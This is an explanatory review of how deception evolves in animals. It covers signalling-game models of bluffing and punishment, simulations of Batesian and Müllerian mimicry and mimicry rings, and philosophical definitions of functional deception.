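Most of these models have one kind of receiver. In *Why animals lie*, Rowell, Ellner and Reeve (2006) showed that substantial lying can coexist with belief. This result assumes that several receivers, or several types of receiver, with different payoffs overhear each signal, and that senders and receivers keep adjusting their behaviour, by learning or evolving, to whatever is currently advantageous.

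The New York Times illustrates the model with green frogs. A male calls to attract females and usually courts those that arrive. But other males eavesdrop and try to intercept the females, so a caller sometimes attacks whatever approaches. Eavesdroppers would do well if callers never attacked, but the attacks make eavesdropping risky. Females still do better to trust the call than to ignore it.

A simplified example shows why a second listener can make such a mixture last. Suppose a female gains 2 by approaching a male that courts her and loses 1 by approaching one that attacks. She should approach if more than a third of calls are genuine. An eavesdropper gains 1 by approaching a genuine caller and loses 4 by approaching one that attacks, so it should approach only if more than 80% of calls are genuine.

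If more than 80% of calls are genuine, eavesdroppers become more common and attacking becomes more worthwhile. If fewer are, eavesdroppers stay away and callers do better by courting. The balance is therefore at 80%, where eavesdroppers break even but females gain an average of 1.4 per approach. This shows that adding a listener that is harder to fool can protect one that is easier to fool. In the hybrid equilibrium of the begging game, by contrast, the parent is the only listener, and bluffing rises until the parent gains nothing by responding.

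Rowell and colleagues also applied their model to bluffing over mates and territories. Reeve told The New York Times that the model still needed detailed experimental tests. One possible test is to compare species, since solitary animals may evolve to be more honest than those in large societies, where more listeners overhear each signal.

In *Honesty and deception in populations of selfish, adaptive individuals*, Catteeuw and Manderick found that honest signalling can emerge among individuals that learn, even where it is not evolutionarily stable. In those cases honesty and dishonesty coexist, so signals can still be useful when a stability calculation rules out full honesty.

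### Remembering lies

A receiver that meets the same sender repeatedly can stop believing that sender while still believing others. Silk, Kaldor and Boyd (2000), in *Cheap talk when interests conflict*, used a game model to show that low-cost signals can evolve between animals with conflicting interests if they interact repeatedly. Earlier work had found that such signals could be stable if both animals had a strong enough interest in coordinating, but in this model the signals could evolve without that condition. Silk and colleagues also report that female rhesus macaques use honest, low-cost calls to ease interactions in which their interests conflict.

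Suppose a receiver never again believes a sender that has lied to it. A lie gains the sender 3, the receiver's trust is worth 1 to the sender at each later meeting, and the chance of another meeting is always *w*. The sender can expect *w*/(1 − *w*) further meetings, so it loses more than it gains by lying if *w* is above 0.75. If the receiver discovers only half of all lies, *w* must be above about 0.86 for lying to be a net loss.

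This works only if the receiver discovers at least some of the lies. A parent that has fed a begging chick may never learn whether the chick was hungry. Rich and Zollman (2015), in *Honesty through repeated interactions*, showed that the parent does not need to know. Their parent tracks only how often a chick begs, and feeds it each time unless it has been begging more often than some limit.

In the begging example from the earlier sections, one child in ten is needy. After allowing for the parent's loss, a needy child gains 0.7 by being fed and a healthy one gains 0.2. If the parent's limit is 10%, a child that signals more than one time in ten loses its meals, so it does best to signal only when it is needy. This keeps the child honest even if signalling itself doesn't reduce its fitness, and the parent never has to detect a lie.

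Honesty is only one of many equilibria in this model, since with these values any limit up to 50% gives one. If the limit is below 10%, needy children sometimes go unfed, and if it is above 10%, healthy children can bluff until they reach it. At 50%, about 44% of healthy children bluff, as many as in the hybrid equilibrium, but the parent responds to every signal instead of half of them.

A strict limit is also vulnerable to drift. While all children signal only one time in ten, a parent with a limit of 30% treats them exactly as a parent with a limit of 10% does, so selection favours neither parent until some children start to bluff. Sangati's agents had a similar weakness, because their means of punishing bad senders could drift when unused.

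Rich and Zollman suggest testing the idea by making chicks appear to beg far more than usual, because most experiments have kept begging within its natural range. The evidence is mixed. Several rodents and primates pay less attention to individuals that call too often, but meerkats do not seem to. Common cuckoo chicks get food from reed warblers by begging more often than the warblers' own chicks do, which suggests that warblers do not enforce a strict limit on begging.

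### Checking a signal

A receiver can check a signal before responding, rather than rely on memory. Lachmann and colleagues expect signals that are easy to produce to survive where this is possible, as when a sparrow approaches a rival to test whether its throat patch is honest. But checking takes time and can be dangerous. Suppose a check causes the receiver a loss of *K* and reveals every lie, preventing a loss of CR whenever the signal is false. Checking is then worthwhile only if the share of false signals is greater than *K*/CR.

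With CR at 1 and *K* at 0.1, receivers gain by checking only when more than 10% of signals are false. Lying can therefore spread to about that level, but more checking will then make it less profitable. Without checks, receivers in the first example would keep responding until 67% of signals were false. When *K* is low, checking keeps false signals well below the level at which receivers would stop responding, but it can't eliminate lying, because receivers that met no liars would stop checking.

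In this calculation, heavier punishment reduces how much checking is needed to deter lying, but the share of lies still settles near *K*/CR. Suppose a lie adds 4 to the sender's payoff if the receiver does not check, and sending the signal subtracts 1 either way. Lying stops being worthwhile once three-quarters of receivers check. If a sender that is caught also loses 11 in a fight, the threshold falls to a fifth. If punishing also lowers the receiver's payoff, checking becomes less attractive and lies become more common.

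Lachmann and colleagues use punishment by listeners to explain how human words can have arbitrary meanings even though people's interests conflict. Any sound can mean anything, as long as listeners understand it and penalise its misuse. The choice of signal is more limited when honesty depends on how hard the signal is to produce, because a signal of strength must then be hard for a weak animal to make.

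### Lies among neighbours

Which senders and receivers meet can matter as much as what receivers remember or check. *Evolution of honesty in higher-order social networks* (Kumar, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which a sender rolls a die and tells a group of receivers either the true or a false result. Each receiver believes the message or picks another number. If a receiver picks the wrong number, the sender gets *s* and the receiver gets *r*. The simulations covered several kinds of lie, including those that benefit the sender and harm the receiver (*s* > 0 and *r* < 0).

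In a game where one sender tells one receiver the roll of a six-sided die and lies are harmful, the only equilibrium has the sender telling the truth one time in six and the receiver believing the sender one time in six. These messages are no more accurate than guesses, so the receiver would do just as well without them.

Kumar and colleagues then made each receiver's payoff depend on how many others in the group were wrong. During an epidemic, for instance, a person who disbelieves a false rumour may still suffer if neighbours act on it. In the version with the clearest results, receivers that named the right number gained a little when others were wrong, and those that named the wrong one lost a little more.

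In one simulation, each of 500 agents had a rule for sending signals and a rule for receiving them, and tended to copy agents with higher scores. When everyone interacted with everyone else, almost no agents both told the truth and believed what they heard. When the agents were arranged in a ring of overlapping groups of four, almost 70% did both. That share fell as groups grew, and was close to zero in groups of ten or more.

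When lies were harmful, honesty spread only where a lie harmed the receiver more than it benefited the sender, as when *s* was 0.2 and *r* was −0.3. This is probably because agents in small groups exchanged signals with the same few neighbours whose strategies they copied. Liars surrounded by liars lost more as receivers than they gained as senders, while honest agents with honest neighbours avoided that loss. In a large group, a liar can benefit from lying to many agents that do not share its strategy.

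The researchers repeated the simulation on networks built from records of face-to-face contact. Truthful, trusting agents made up about 17% of the population on a primary school's network, 30% on a high school's, 32% on a workplace's and more than 60% on a conference's. The agents were simulated, so these figures don't measure how honest the real pupils or staff were. Online networks may have a different structure, and the model did not include senders that compete for an audience.

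The simulations also show why the number of true messages is a poor measure of honesty. In some well-mixed populations, lying spread at first and receivers learned to disbelieve everything. Senders that gained from receivers' mistakes then did best by telling the truth, because a receiver that rejects a true message always names the wrong number, while one that rejects a lie names the right number one time in five. Nearly every message in these populations was then true, and senders benefited because receivers didn't believe them.

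## How does mimicry evolve in simulated predators and prey?

The false signals discussed so far are mostly acts, such as alarm calls or threats, which a sender can give or withhold each time. Other animals carry a false signal on their bodies all their lives. A hoverfly with black and yellow stripes looks like a wasp but has no sting, and a bird that has learned to avoid wasps may avoid the hoverfly too.

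The wasp's stripes are a warning colour, a conspicuous pattern on an animal that has a defence such as a sting or a poison. Turner (1984), in *Mimicry*, reviews several explanations for why defended animals are easy to see. Birds may learn faster about bright colours, or about anything that stands out from its background. Some poisons act slowly, and a bird that falls ill after eating several insects can more easily connect the illness with one that looked unusual. Bright colours are also hard to mistake for the greens and browns of edible prey. Franks, Ruxton and Sherratt (2009), in *Warning Signals Evolve to Disengage Batesian Mimics*, found support for this last idea in their model, where the least profitable prey evolved the most conspicuous signals.

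The first bright individuals would still have attracted predators that had not yet learned to avoid them. Turner thinks kinship probably helped. If insects live in family groups, a bird that eats one and falls ill may then avoid that insect's siblings.

The naturalist Henry Walter Bates described mimicry in butterflies in 1862. In Batesian mimicry, an edible species (the mimic) resembles a defended one (the model). In Müllerian mimicry, two or more defended species share a pattern, as bees and wasps do. A predator that confuses two defended species is not harmed by the mistake, because it should avoid both. In Batesian mimicry, the predator misses a good meal, and this has become the standard example of deception through appearance rather than behaviour. Hoverflies, for example, evolved to look like wasps because birds more often ate the flies that looked less like them. A hoverfly does not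 choose when to look like a wasp, and whether the resemblance counts as deception depends on the definition, which the next section discusses.

### When should a predator attack?

Suppose a bird can't tell mimics from models. It gains B by eating a mimic and loses L by attacking a model. If a share *m* of the insects with this pattern are mimics, attacking pays on average if

*m*B > (1 − *m*)L,

or, rearranged,

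*m* > L/(B + L).

If B is 1 and L is 3, the bird should attack only when mimics make up more than 75% of the insects with the pattern. This limit is similar to a receiver's tolerance for false alarms, except that here the signal deters the receiver from acting. The table shows how many mimics a model can protect when B is 1.

| Loss from attacking a model (L) | Share of mimics above which attacking pays | Mimics that each model can protect |
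|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 9 | 90% | 9 |
| 30 | 97% | 30 |

A bird that knew *m* exactly would attack none of these insects when *m* was just below the limit and all of them when it was just above. Real birds learn from small samples, so protection fades more gradually. If half the insects are mimics, the first three a young bird catches have a 12.5% chance of all being edible. If three-quarters are mimics, the chance is 42%. The advantage of being a mimic therefore generally falls as mimics become more common, which biologists call negative frequency dependence. *Survival benefits in mimicry* (Mikaberidze and Haque, 2008) models a learning predator with differential equations and finds a density at which the mimic benefits most.

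The rule also changes if the bird has something else to eat. If it could gain A from other prey in the time an attack takes, it should attack only if *m* is greater than (L + A)/(B + L), which is 85% if A is 0.4, B is 1 and L is 3. If other prey are as good as the mimic, the bird should never risk an attack. Honma, Takakura and Nishida similarly concluded in *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* (2008) that when other food is plentiful, predators don't need to find out whether a warningly coloured insect is edible, so mimics do their models much less harm.

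### A bird that learns and forgets

Turner simulated a predator that learns from experience which butterflies to attack. He imagined a jacamar, an insect-eating tropical bird, that sees one butterfly every five minutes and attacks an unfamiliar pattern half the time. If the butterfly is nasty, the bird's chance of attacking that pattern again falls to a fifth of its previous value, from 0.5 to 0.1. If it is pleasant, the chance of refusing falls to a fifth, so the chance of attacking rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The bird also forgets, because each probability moves 2% of the way back towards 0.5 every five minutes, so half the effect of a lesson wears off in about three hours. In the same year, Turner, Kearney and Exton published a paper on this "Monte Carlo predator", so called because random numbers decide each attack.

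The bird met four kinds of butterfly equally often: an edible one, a nasty one, and a model and a mimic that looked identical. Its response to the pattern shared by the model and mimic kept changing, depending on which of the two it had last eaten. It attacked the pair much less often than the edible butterfly and slightly more often than the nasty one, so the resemblance helped the mimic a lot and harmed the model a little.

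### The chase

Mimics make the shared pattern less safe, so selection favours models that look different from the mimics, and mimics that change to match them. Turner simulated one round of this selection using butterflies with white spots on their wings. Mimics had zero to four spots and models had one to five. The simulated bird could not tell the species apart, and what it learned from a butterfly with two spots also affected, though less strongly, how it treated butterflies with one or three.

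After one generation, the mimics' average had risen from 2.00 spots to 2.22, and the models' from 3.00 to 3.12. The mimics' average rose almost twice as much, so the gap shrank from 1.00 to 0.90. Selection on the mimics was stronger because a mimic gains more from the resemblance than a model loses.

A model with a new pattern from a single large mutation would no longer resemble its mimics, but it would be rare, and predators that had never tasted its pattern would attack it. A mimic can benefit from the same kind of mutation because its new pattern is one that predators already avoid. Turner therefore expected mimics to evolve toward their models faster than the models could evolve away.

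Sergey Gavrilets and Alan Hastings asked when the chase would continue instead of ending in a settled resemblance. In *Coevolutionary chase in two-species systems with applications to mimicry* (1998), they gave each species two variants of one gene and let both evolve. The outcome depended heavily on how strongly individuals affected the survival of members of the other species compared with members of their own. That fits Turner's account of why models cannot easily escape, since a defended animal gains protection from looking like the rest of its species. Gavrilets and Hastings suggested that biologists look for a chase by recording how common different patterns are over long periods.

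In 1999, Noél Holmgren and Magnus Enquist studied the evolution of mimicry using artificial neural networks as predators. A later simulation with neural-network predators, *Coevolution of exploiter specialization and victim mimicry can be cyclic and saltational*, included prey with high, moderate and low defences. For the first 6,000 generations, the prey's appearance varied only slightly around its starting point, while the predators split into three lineages. One lineage attacked all three kinds of prey, and the other two each specialised in one of the more palatable kinds. The populations then entered a repeating cycle of changes. Turner's simulation could not have shown predators and prey changing in response to each other, because his bird always followed the same learning rule.

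### Why the rarer species gains more

It is harder to see why two defended species should resemble each other. Fritz Müller argued in *Ituna and Thyridia; a remarkable case of Mimicry in Butterflies* (1879) that if young birds have to learn by tasting which butterflies are nasty, two species with the same pattern can share the losses.

In his example, birds in a region must kill 1,200 butterflies with a given pattern each summer before they learn to avoid it. Species A has 2,000 members and species B has 10,000.

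| | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Deaths if the species look different | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Deaths if they look alike | 200 | 1,000 |
| Lives saved by resemblance | 1,000 | 200 |
| Lives saved as a share of the population | 50% | 2% |

Müller's figures are right, although the English translation mislabels the last row as percentages of the total loss. The rarer species saves five times as many lives, in a population a fifth of the size, so each of its members gains 25 times as much. In general, if the populations are *a*₁ and *a*₂,

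(gain per member of species 1) / (gain per member of species 2) = (*a*₂/*a*₁)².

If one species is a thousand times rarer than another, it gains a million times as much per member from their resemblance. Selection on the rarer species is then so much stronger that nearly all the change may happen in that species, making it look like a copy of the more common one even though both are defended.

Müller's argument depends on birds having to learn which insects to avoid. He accepted that resemblance would bring no benefit if birds inherited this knowledge. When the Entomological Society of London heard the translation, Jenner Weir objected that birds in his aviary almost never examined distasteful larvae, a habit he thought they had inherited. Turner reports later evidence that starlings have an inborn tendency to avoid wasp patterns. Many birds still have to learn about most insects, but any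 inborn avoidance reduces the number of victims and therefore the benefit Müller calculated.

### When one species is better defended

Müller assumed that both species were equally unpleasant to eat. If one is only mildly unpleasant, its resemblance to the other could help or harm the more unpleasant species. Turner varied the mimic's taste in his simulation. A shared pattern protected both species better than separate patterns when the mimic was at all unpleasant, but it harmed the species it mimicked when the mimic was at all pleasant.

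That result follows from the bird's learning rule. Each unpleasant meal lowers the bird's chance of attacking, and a mildly unpleasant one lowers it by less. In 1976, James Huheey assumed that a predator avoids a pattern until it has seen a fixed number of insects with that pattern, and concluded that the nastier species always loses. Turner thought it very unlikely that a bird would refuse ten monarch butterflies, keeping count, and then attack the eleventh. Honma and colleagues attribute Huheey's result to a different assumption, that the overall pressure from predators stays constant.

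In the 1990s Michael Speed proposed a learning rule that makes it more plausible for mimicry to harm the better-defended species. His simulated predators settled on a different attack rate for each level of defence, so a mildly unpleasant meal could make them more willing to attack a pattern they had been avoiding. Suppose a predator would attack a strongly defended species in 10% of encounters and a weakly defended one in 40%. If the two look alike, are equally common and teach the predator equally fast, it will settle at about 25%. The weakly defended species then gains at the other's expense, as a Batesian mimic does, but because both species are defended, Speed called this quasi-Batesian mimicry.

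Experiments with birds have not settled the dispute. *The golden mimicry complex uses a wide spectrum of defence* cites conflicting results from great tits. In one experiment, the birds attacked artificial models more often when they frequently met less defended mimics and had little other food. In another, wild-caught great tits avoided four similarly coloured bug species equally, although the bugs' defences differed.

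Hunger may explain part of the difference. A mildly toxic insect can be a net loss to a well-fed bird but a net gain to a starving one, so the same insect could be a Müllerian mimic in summer and closer to a Batesian one in a hard winter. In *The Impact of Detoxification Costs and Predation Risk on Foraging*, Halpin, Skelhorn and colleagues (2017) similarly modelled predators whose best choice of prey depended on their own condition and on the danger from their own predators. If hunger does have this effect, neither Turner's learning rule nor Speed's applies to every predator at all times.

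### How mimicry rings form

A mimicry ring is a group of species that share a warning pattern. *Mimicry between adult rove beetles and assassin bug nymphs with unequal defenses* reports that rings contain from two species to more than a hundred. The bumblebees of north-west Europe have five patterns, and Turner counts five distinct rings among the butterflies of the South American rainforest. Müller's reasoning implies that all the defended species in a region should instead end up in one ring, because each added species spreads the losses further.

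Daniel Franks and Jason Noble, whose food game appeared in earlier sections, simulated how rings form. They began with a simple world, which Franks and Noble, in *Conditions for the evolution of mimicry*, described in 2002. Each prey animal had one of 20 colours arranged in a circle, so the greatest possible distance between two colours was 10 steps. Each species had 100 members and a fixed taste. In every generation a single learning predator faced 30 pairs of prey and had to eat one animal from each pair. The survivors reproduced, and a colour occasionally mutated by one step. Franks and Noble ran the program for 5,000 generations with different combinations of species:

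- An edible and a defended species came to look alike however different they had been at the start.
- Two defended species came to look alike only if they began within about four steps of each other.
- When an edible species joined two defended ones, it chased one of them around the circle until the two defended species met, and these then stayed together.

The edible species could change colour so much because its unusual individuals did best. The predator preferred colours it knew belonged to edible prey, so an edible animal gained by changing colour even before it resembled a defended species. In a defended species, by contrast, a mutant with an unfamiliar colour loses the protection of its species' pattern, and gains nothing until it is close enough to another warning pattern for the predator to confuse the two.

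In *The Origins of Mimicry Rings*, Franks and Noble (2002) next simulated 20 defended species, each with 300 members. Two genes, with values from 1 to 200, now determined an animal's appearance. The 160 predators learned and forgot much as Turner's bird did, and in each generation an inexperienced predator replaced the oldest one. After 200,000 generations, most of the 20 runs had produced five or six rings, and none fewer than four. The rings had changed very little over the last 50,000 generations, so they were probably not merging.

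Adding four edible species reduced the usual number of mimicry rings to four. The edible species had become Batesian mimics and made the rings shift until some came close enough to merge. Franks and Noble (2003), in *Batesian mimics influence mimicry ring evolution*, then varied the number of edible species from none to ten. The number of rings fell as they added the first few, but adding more than four had no further effect. In the simple world, a large excess of edible prey almost completely prevented two defended species from converging, probably because the predator no longer had much reason to avoid the shared colour. Moderate numbers of deceptive mimics can therefore bring honest signallers together, while large numbers can keep them apart. Franks and Noble predict that large rings in nature should have proportionally more Batesian mimics than small rings.

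Other explanations for separate rings involve geography. *Habitat generalist species constrain the diversity of mimicry rings in heterogeneous habitats* (Birskis-Barros, Freitas and Guimarães, 2021) uses simulations and network theory to examine how different habitats, and species that use several of them, affect the number of rings. Franks and Noble's prey all shared one habitat, so differences between habitats can't be the only reason that rings stay separate.

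At the end of the 2003 paper, Franks and Noble repeat Turner's question of why Batesian mimicry isn't more common in nature if it evolves so easily in simulations. One likely reason is that colours in their simulations served only to attract or deter predators that had already seen the prey. Real edible insects often depend on camouflage, and one that looked halfway between a leaf and a wasp would be easy to see without scaring off predators. Turner points out that mimicry of warning colours is very rare among caterpillars, and that in many butterflies only the females are mimics, perhaps because the males need their original colours for courtship or to deal with rivals.

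Turner thinks mimics usually cross this gap in two stages. A large mutation produces a rough resemblance, and smaller ones then refine it. In breeding experiments with swallowtail butterflies, Cyril Clarke and Philip Sheppard found that most of one species' resemblance to its model came from a single gene, which turned the wings from yellow to black. Several other genes adjusted the details.

### Predators that evolve too

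Franks and Noble decided in advance how their predators would learn, whereas Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues let avoidance evolve from nothing in *From Cues to Signals* (2014). They used Avida, software in which small computer programs, called organisms, copy themselves with random errors and compete to reproduce. Each organism started as 100 instructions that made it wander, eat and reproduce. If a mutation added an attack instruction, the organism could kill others and take a quarter of the resources they had gathered.

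The software made half of all newborn prey poisonous, a quarter safe and a quarter potential mimics. Potential mimics were also safe to eat, but could evolve an instruction that changed which class they appeared to belong to. Predators could evolve to attack only prey with a particular appearance. A predator that ate poisonous prey lost a share of its stored resources. Lehmann and colleagues tested nine shares, from 1% to 100%, and ran 30 populations at each for about 4,200 generations.

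Predators seldom evolved to avoid poisonous prey when the loss was below 20%, but did so in every population when it was 40% or more. Mimics clearly preferred looking poisonous at losses of 30% and 40%, but not at 10% and 20%.

The predator's rule helps explain why weak poison had so little effect. An organism needed 10 units of resources to reproduce. With a 10% poison, a predator that had stored 9 units would lose 0.9 by eating poisonous prey and gain 0.25 by eating safe prey that had gathered 1 unit, so it should attack prey of uncertain safety only if more than 78% were safe. A predator that had stored 1 unit would lose only 0.1, and should attack if more than 29% were safe. Selection against eating poisonous prey was therefore weak for much of a predator's life. Lehmann and colleagues also thought that predators could have benefited from avoiding weak poisons, but that selection was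 too weak for avoidance to evolve in the time available.

When mimics were present, predators evolved to avoid poisonous-looking prey only if the poison was stronger, but the mimics did not cause them to abandon this avoidance. The experiment's design made continued avoidance more likely because it capped each class of prey at 1,000. Poisonous prey stayed close to that limit once predators left them alone, so mimics could make up no more than about half of the prey that looked poisonous. The experiment did not test what would happen if successful mimics could multiply freely.

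In Avida, the software assigned the poisonous prey their appearance, which made it a cue rather than an evolved warning signal. Predators evolved to use this cue, and mimics then evolved to exploit the predators' response. A deceptive signal can therefore evolve without an honest signal to copy, as long as receivers already respond to a reliable cue.

### Why poor mimics persist

Many hoverflies are such crude copies of wasps that people can easily tell them apart. If birds can too, selection should improve the copies.

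One explanation for imperfect mimicry follows from the predator's rule. Suppose a bird can tell from a fly's slightly wrong stripes that it is 90% likely to be harmless. If attacking a wasp harms the bird three times as much as eating a fly benefits it, the bird should attack anything more than 75% likely to be harmless, including this fly. If the harm is 30 times the benefit, the threshold rises to 97% and the bird should leave the fly alone. The fly then gains little from a closer resemblance. The same is true if the fly is a very small meal, or if wasps are so common that even a doubtful-looking insect is probably a wasp. Lehmann and colleagues cite the mimics of venomous coral snakes, which are most accurate at the edge of the coral snakes' range and less accurate where coral snakes are abundant.

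They also tested poor mimicry in Avida by letting predators see through the disguise 90% of the time. When the poison took 30% or more of a predator's store, the share of mimics that looked poisonous was only 29% to 41% of the share with perfect disguises. They conclude that even a very poor disguise can evolve if the poison is strong enough. The figures are weak evidence for this, because some mimics looked poisonous even when predators did not avoid poisonous prey, so some would probably have looked that way by chance.

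Lehmann and colleagues also suggest that mimicry can evolve gradually, without the large first mutation that Turner described. But their prey had only three possible appearances, and a mimic could switch completely from one to another. No prey looked halfway between edible and poisonous, so the simulation could not test whether mimicry can evolve in small steps.

Other explanations concern what predators have learned. Thomas Sherratt proposed in 2002 that a mimic whose predators know several different models may do best by partly resembling them all. Gilbert (2005) reviewed the evidence on hoverflies and concluded that, of the recent theories, only this one accounted for all the facts. Chittka and Osorio (2007), in *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry?*, argue that inborn biases, such as a possible aversion to stripes, are usually weak and that experience easily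 overrides them.

Most of these accounts treat the numbers of models and mimics as fixed, although protection should allow a mimic to become more common, which would make its disguise less effective. In a recent model, *Predator decision‐making shapes the dynamics and stability of mimicry systems*, Sun and Ke made the predator's ability to recognise prey depend on how abundant the prey are, and examined whether imperfect mimics can persist alongside their models. Researchers can also now make intermediate forms not found in nature. In *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) used artificial prey to study how protection changes with appearance, a relationship that simulations have so far had to assume.

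## Can an agent deceive without intending to?

In everyday speech, deceiving someone means deliberately making them believe something false. A hoverfly that looks like a wasp has no such purpose, yet biologists call its stripes deceptive. Biologists are using a functional notion of deception, which depends on what a signal does and whom it benefits. Biologists and philosophers define functional deception in several ways, and even the hoverfly is deceptive under only some of these definitions.

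### Four definitions

Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, start from the traditional philosophical definition. One agent deceives another if and only if:

1. it causes the other to have a false belief, and
2. it does so intentionally.

The second condition separates deception from honest mistakes, but it also excludes most animals.

In the 1980s the primatologists Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne described what they called tactical deception:

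1. An animal performs an act from its normal repertoire.
2. It does so where another individual is likely to misinterpret the act.
3. The animal benefits from the misinterpretation.

This fits the tufted capuchin monkeys that Artiga and Paternotte (2017) describe in *Deception*. Low-ranking monkeys give alarm calls when there is no predator, which distracts dominant monkeys from food. It does not fit a hoverfly, which has no honest everyday use for its stripes.

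Searcy and Nowicki's definition covers both animals. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, sets it out like this:

1. A receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller.
2. The receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X.
3. X is not the case.

Birch objects that almost any response is appropriate to some possible message. Fleeing would be the right response to an alarm call that meant "poachers are coming". Taken literally, the definition makes the call deceptive whenever the caller benefits and there are no poachers, even if there is a leopard.

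The philosopher Brian Skyrms avoided the question of what signals mean. In his 2010 book *Signals*, a signal is deceptive if:

1. it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one,
2. senders use it systematically and benefit, and
3. the receiver loses.

To apply the second and third conditions, Skyrms compares each party's payoff with what it would have got if the receiver had known the true state. For the first, he measures the information that a signal *m* carries about a state *q* as

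*I*(*m*, *q*) = log₂[*P*(*q* | *m*) / *P*(*q*)].

A signal carries misinformation if it raises the probability of a false state or lowers the probability of the true one. These probabilities are frequencies in the population, so the receiver doesn't need to have beliefs.

### The bluffing child

In the hybrid equilibrium of the begging game, 10% of all children are needy, compared with 20% of those who signal. A signal therefore doubles the probability that a child is needy, which amounts to log₂ 2 = 1 bit of information in favour of need. When the child is healthy, that information supports a false conclusion.

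A parent that knew the child was healthy would keep the food. Instead it gives food in response to half of all signals, which raises a healthy signaller's inclusive fitness by an average of 0.1 and lowers the parent's by 0.025. This meets Skyrms's conditions, but only because his games leave out the cost of signalling. In this example the signal costs 0.1, which equals the average gain from a bluff because healthy children at a hybrid equilibrium must do equally well whether or not they bluff. After subtracting that cost, the child benefits only from bluffs that succeed.

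Under Skyrms's theory, no signal can be false, including the bluff. He defines a signal's content as the list of states that the signal does not rule out. A signal doesn't rule out any state in which senders ever use it, so its content is always true. Begging at the hybrid equilibrium rules out neither state, so it has no content.

As a remedy, Birch's *Propositional content in signalling systems* (2014) proposed that a signal's content is what it would indicate at the nearest separating equilibrium, where each state has its own signal. In the begging example, raising the cost of the signal from 0.1 to 0.2 would create an equilibrium at which only needy children signal. Begging therefore means "needy", and a healthy child that begs is sending a false signal. The proposal gives no clear answer where several separating equilibria are equally near, or where no small change to the game would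 create one.

### Half-truths and mimics

Fallis and Lewis describe a species with terrestrial, amphibious and aquatic females in equal numbers. A male can mate on land, in the water or on the beach. Terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal, and a male that receives it does best to go to the beach. If the female is amphibious, her payoff there is 10 and his is 8. Had he known her type, he would have chosen the water, where his payoff would have been 10 and hers 2. Her signal also raised the chance that she was terrestrial from a third to a half, so by Skyrms's conditions she deceived him.

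Fallis and Lewis think Skyrms's test is wrong to count evidence as misleading whenever it raises the probability of a false state. In their shell game example, a ball is under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find nothing. The probability that the ball is under the first cup rises from a third to a half, and so does the probability for the second. One of those cups is empty, but you haven't been misled, because you have correctly eliminated a possibility. Oddly, the test can also count both a change in probabilities and its reversal as misleading. Suppose the first of three equally likely states is true. Evidence that raises the first two to 40% each and lowers the third to 20% is misleading by the test, because the second state is false. Evidence that then makes all three equally likely again is also misleading, because it raises the probability of the third state, which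 is false too.

On one proposal, a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender benefits in a way that makes its use non-accidental. The bluffing child's signal still qualifies, because it lowers the receiver's probability for the true state, "healthy", from 90% to 80%.

The hoverfly becomes a problem because its stripes only rule out plain flies, as the empty cup rules out one hiding place. Suppose that 10% of insects are wasps, 10% are hoverflies and 80% are plain edible flies. When a bird sees stripes, the chance that the insect is a wasp rises from 10% to 50%, and so does the chance that it is a hoverfly. If stripes count as a signal, they still meet Skyrms's conditions, because they raise the chance of a wasp, the hoverfly survives and the bird misses a meal. Fallis and Lewis discussed predatory fireflies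 that copy the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that come. They accepted that once this mimicry is established, the flashes are sneaky but not deceptive.

Birch counts that against their definition, since biologists treat such fireflies as a core example of deception. The way they divide up the states also causes a problem. If a bird distinguishes only harmful insects from harmless ones, stripes lower the probability of "harmless" from 90% to 50%. A hoverfly is harmless, so the stripes now mislead by Fallis and Lewis's measure. Birch had already named this the partition problem. Any theory based on information needs a list of states, and he had no principled way of choosing one. For the hoverfly, though, payoffs may offer a way to choose, because the bird has the same interest in every edible fly.

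Fallis and Lewis changed their verdict on mimicry in *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), which offers a new account of what signals mean. On this account, mimicry does mislead its victims.

### Silence, and manipulation without falsehood

An animal that finds food and keeps quiet can mislead others if finders usually call. Suppose there is food half the time and finders call 80% of the time. Silence then lowers the chance of food from 50% to about 17%. If finders never called, silence would carry no information. Skyrms's definition can therefore cover a withheld signal by treating silence as a signal. Many philosophers would still distinguish deceiving someone from leaving them uninformed, but in this example the receiver ends up with a less accurate estimate than if it had never listened.

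Exploiting a receiver's senses is not always deception, but it can be. Bullock imagines a predator that generates a magnetic field to attract prey that swim north because real north leads to food. The prey respond as they would if the predator's direction were really north, so the case fits the biological definitions of deception well.

In Noble's simulation of sensory bias, by contrast, senders called when they had found food. Receivers lost by approaching, but the calls were evidence of something true, so the senders manipulated receivers without deceiving them. An observer who looked only at who gained and who lost would confuse manipulation with deception.

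### Errors that pay and lies that help

Suppose a bird mistakes a falling leaf for a hawk and gives an alarm call. The flock scatters and the caller eats the food left behind. This meets Searcy and Nowicki's conditions for deception, although the caller was only mistaken. Skyrms excludes such accidents by requiring systematic use.

Fallis and Lewis show that Skyrms's test of whether the sender benefits is not enough, because selection can remove a signal that his definition treats as a successful deception. In one of their games, a sender in the second of two states gets 4 by sending a misleading signal and would get nothing if the receiver knew the truth, so it benefits by Skyrms's comparison. But it would get 12 from an uninformative signal, and its average payoff in that state is 4.5, so the misleading signal becomes rarer under replicator dynamics.

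Skyrms's definition of deception can also exclude a misleading signal that spreads because it benefits the sender. In another game, a sender has too few signals to reveal its state. It gets a payoff of 5 from a misleading signal and 2 from the alternative, so the misleading signal spreads. The definition excludes this case because the sender would have got 10 if the receiver had known the true state. But the sender had no way to bring about that outcome, and selection favours whichever of the strategies actually present earns more.

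His third condition, harm to the receiver, rules out white lies. Birch found a plausible animal example of a white lie in the southern pied babbler, a bird of the Kalahari. Adults give a "purr call" when they bring food, and by 14 days old the chicks have learned to beg when they hear it. Researchers sped up this learning by playing recorded calls at every feed. Just after the chicks leave the nest, adults also purr without food in the minutes after an alarm, and the young birds follow them away from the predator.

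The call exploits the fledgling's false expectation of food but makes the fledgling safer, so by Skyrms's definition it cannot be deception. Birch argues that such a definition discourages biologists from looking for similar cases. He doesn't claim that the babblers' behaviour is altruistic, because nobody has shown that calling reduces the caller's lifetime fitness.

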